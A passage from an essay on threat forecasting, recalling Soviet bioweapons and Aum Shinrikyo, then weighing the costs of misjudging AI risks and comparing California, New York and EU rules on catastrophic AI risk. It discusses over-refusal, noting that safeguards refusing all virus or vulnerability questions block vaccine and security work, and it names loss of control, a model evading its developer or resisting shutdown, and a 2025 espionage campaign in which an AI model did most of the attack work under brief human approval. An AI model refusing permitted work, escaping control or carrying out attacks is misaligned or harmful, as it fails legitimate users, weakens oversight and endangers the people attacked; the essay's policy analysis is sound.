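The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected some cheating, especially after anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. Hardly anyone outside the country guessed how large the programme was until a defector revealed it in 1989.

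One reason for the mistake was that the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military value, and it was easy to assume that Soviet generals agreed. The treaty had no inspectors, and Western governments did not get into suspected Soviet sites until 1991. Most countries had stopped vaccinating against smallpox by the early 1980s, while the Soviet military was developing the virus as a weapon. After the defection, Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private. Russia's president admitted the programme in 1992, and Western governments paid its scientists to do civilian work. It is hard to know whether a better estimate would have stopped the programme, since Moscow denied the accusations it did receive.

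Before 1995, many specialists also thought that terrorists wanted attention more than mass death, which made a group like Aum Shinrikyo seem very unlikely. When sarin killed people in Matsumoto in June 1994, the police suspected a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was badly injured in it. By November they had found traces of sarin production near one of the cult's sites, but they had still not raided the cult when it attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, two days before the planned raid.

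Japan banned the making of sarin within weeks of Aum's attack, and in 1996 the US Congress paid to train emergency workers in more than a hundred cities. The training made sense for chemical attacks, which Aum had shown to be possible. The cult's record suggested that biological attacks were harder to carry out, but some later forecasts treated chemical and biological weapons as one threat.

Both the Soviet programme and Aum used known means. Analysts mainly misjudged who would be willing to use them, and tests of AI systems can't measure that part of a threat model. Tests can still mislead people about capability, and recent forecasts have been both too high and too low. Most forecasters expected AI to help novices more than it did in Active Site's laboratory trial, while Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected AI that writes elite exploits to arrive later than now seems likely.

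### What each mistake costs

People who overestimate a threat can block useful work. Safeguards that refuse every question about dangerous viruses also refuse people who develop vaccines or, like Turner, review biosecurity research. The same problem arises in software security, because defenders need to find flaws to fix them. Programs that find flaws automatically have been freely available for years, and according to Kapoor and Narayanan they became mainly defensive tools. If companies made their models useless for this work, ordinary defenders could no longer use them for it, while a determined state could train its own.

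This is a strong reason not to remove the ability altogether, but a weaker reason to give it to everyone at once. Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers in cybersecurity and may do so for some time. Letting vetted defenders use a model first, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, keeps most of the benefit and gives defenders a head start. But this approach mostly helps organisations that already have security teams. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about schools, hospitals and small government offices, which often have nobody to use the tools.

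A dramatic threat can also draw attention away from ordinary ones. While the public debate in 2024 was about deepfakes and elections, people were using the same technology to run scams and to make sexual images of others without their consent. Kapoor and Narayanan count such images among the real dangers of AI, and four of *WIRED*'s 78 election cases were financial scams.

False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. In 2013, the British parliament voted against military action over a chemical attack in Syria. Syria's chemical weapons were real, unlike those Iraq had been accused of having, but the prime minister said that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes something similar with AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, some of the loudest voices demanded extreme measures without the evidence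 to justify them, and that in the backlash, AI's opportunities came to drive many political decisions. Amodei runs a company that such measures would affect, but he has also warned about AI's risks for years.

Underestimating a threat mainly delays the response to it. Amodei also discusses the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Rules written early may therefore address the wrong problem, but waiting may let the damage happen first. When computer worms first spread widely, attackers had the advantage for a while, and teenagers brought down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government action might have reduced the harm. AI companies can be late too, as OpenAI was in updating its framework for Astra.

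### What the laws cover

Three sets of rules now define which AI risks the largest developers have to manage. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has much the same requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. In the European Union, companies can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), to meet their duties under the AI Act.

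| | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | A significant impact on the EU market, with no fixed figure |
| Weapons | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or significantly increasing the potential impact |
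| Cyberattacks | Attacks by the model "with no meaningful human oversight" | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Loss of control | The model evades its developer's or user's control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model |
| Comparison with existing tools | Leaves out information that is already public from another source | Implied, but with no stated baseline |

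A model that helped an amateur make a well-known weapon could count under all three of these definitions, because none of them requires a new kind of weapon.

The American laws make a limited comparison with existing tools. They exclude the risk from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. The California State Assembly lists this exclusion among legislators' changes to the bill. The resulting baseline is similar to today's internet without AI. A company can point to a textbook or website that gives the same information as its chatbot, but not to a rival's chatbot, so the baseline does not rise with each new model.

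The exclusion applies only to information. A model that spots a novice's mistake in the laboratory may use only published facts and still give help that no website could. Neither state requires companies to measure uplift with a control group. Companies must explain how they set and assess their own thresholds, so one could use the tools of 2021 as its baseline and another the latest public models.

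The cyber definition is narrower than many of the threat models described earlier. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write an elite exploit, builds it into a worm and releases the worm personally, causing $10 billion of damage. The model would have removed the bottleneck, but a human would have carried out the attack, so it would probably fall outside the definition. The 2025 espionage campaign is harder to classify, because Claude did most of the work while people approved each stage after a few minutes' thought. The EU code covers attacks that a model enables, so it would include the worm.

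The EU code treats risk modelling as specifying how a risk could come about. It avoids the term "threat modelling" because that term has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. It also borrows the idea of actor tiers. For protecting models from theft, its description of non-state outside attackers is almost the same as RAND's description of OC3.

"Lowering the barriers to entry" needs a baseline, but the definition does not give a year or a set of tools to compare against. The AI Act adds a different comparison, because a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* says the experts who led its drafting expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. This keeps the burden off small developers. But the most advanced models keep improving, so an ability that was rare in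 2026 could be common by 2028 and no longer count as specific to them, even if it were just as dangerous. California's legislators foresaw a similar problem with their own law and wrote that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks that require further legislation.
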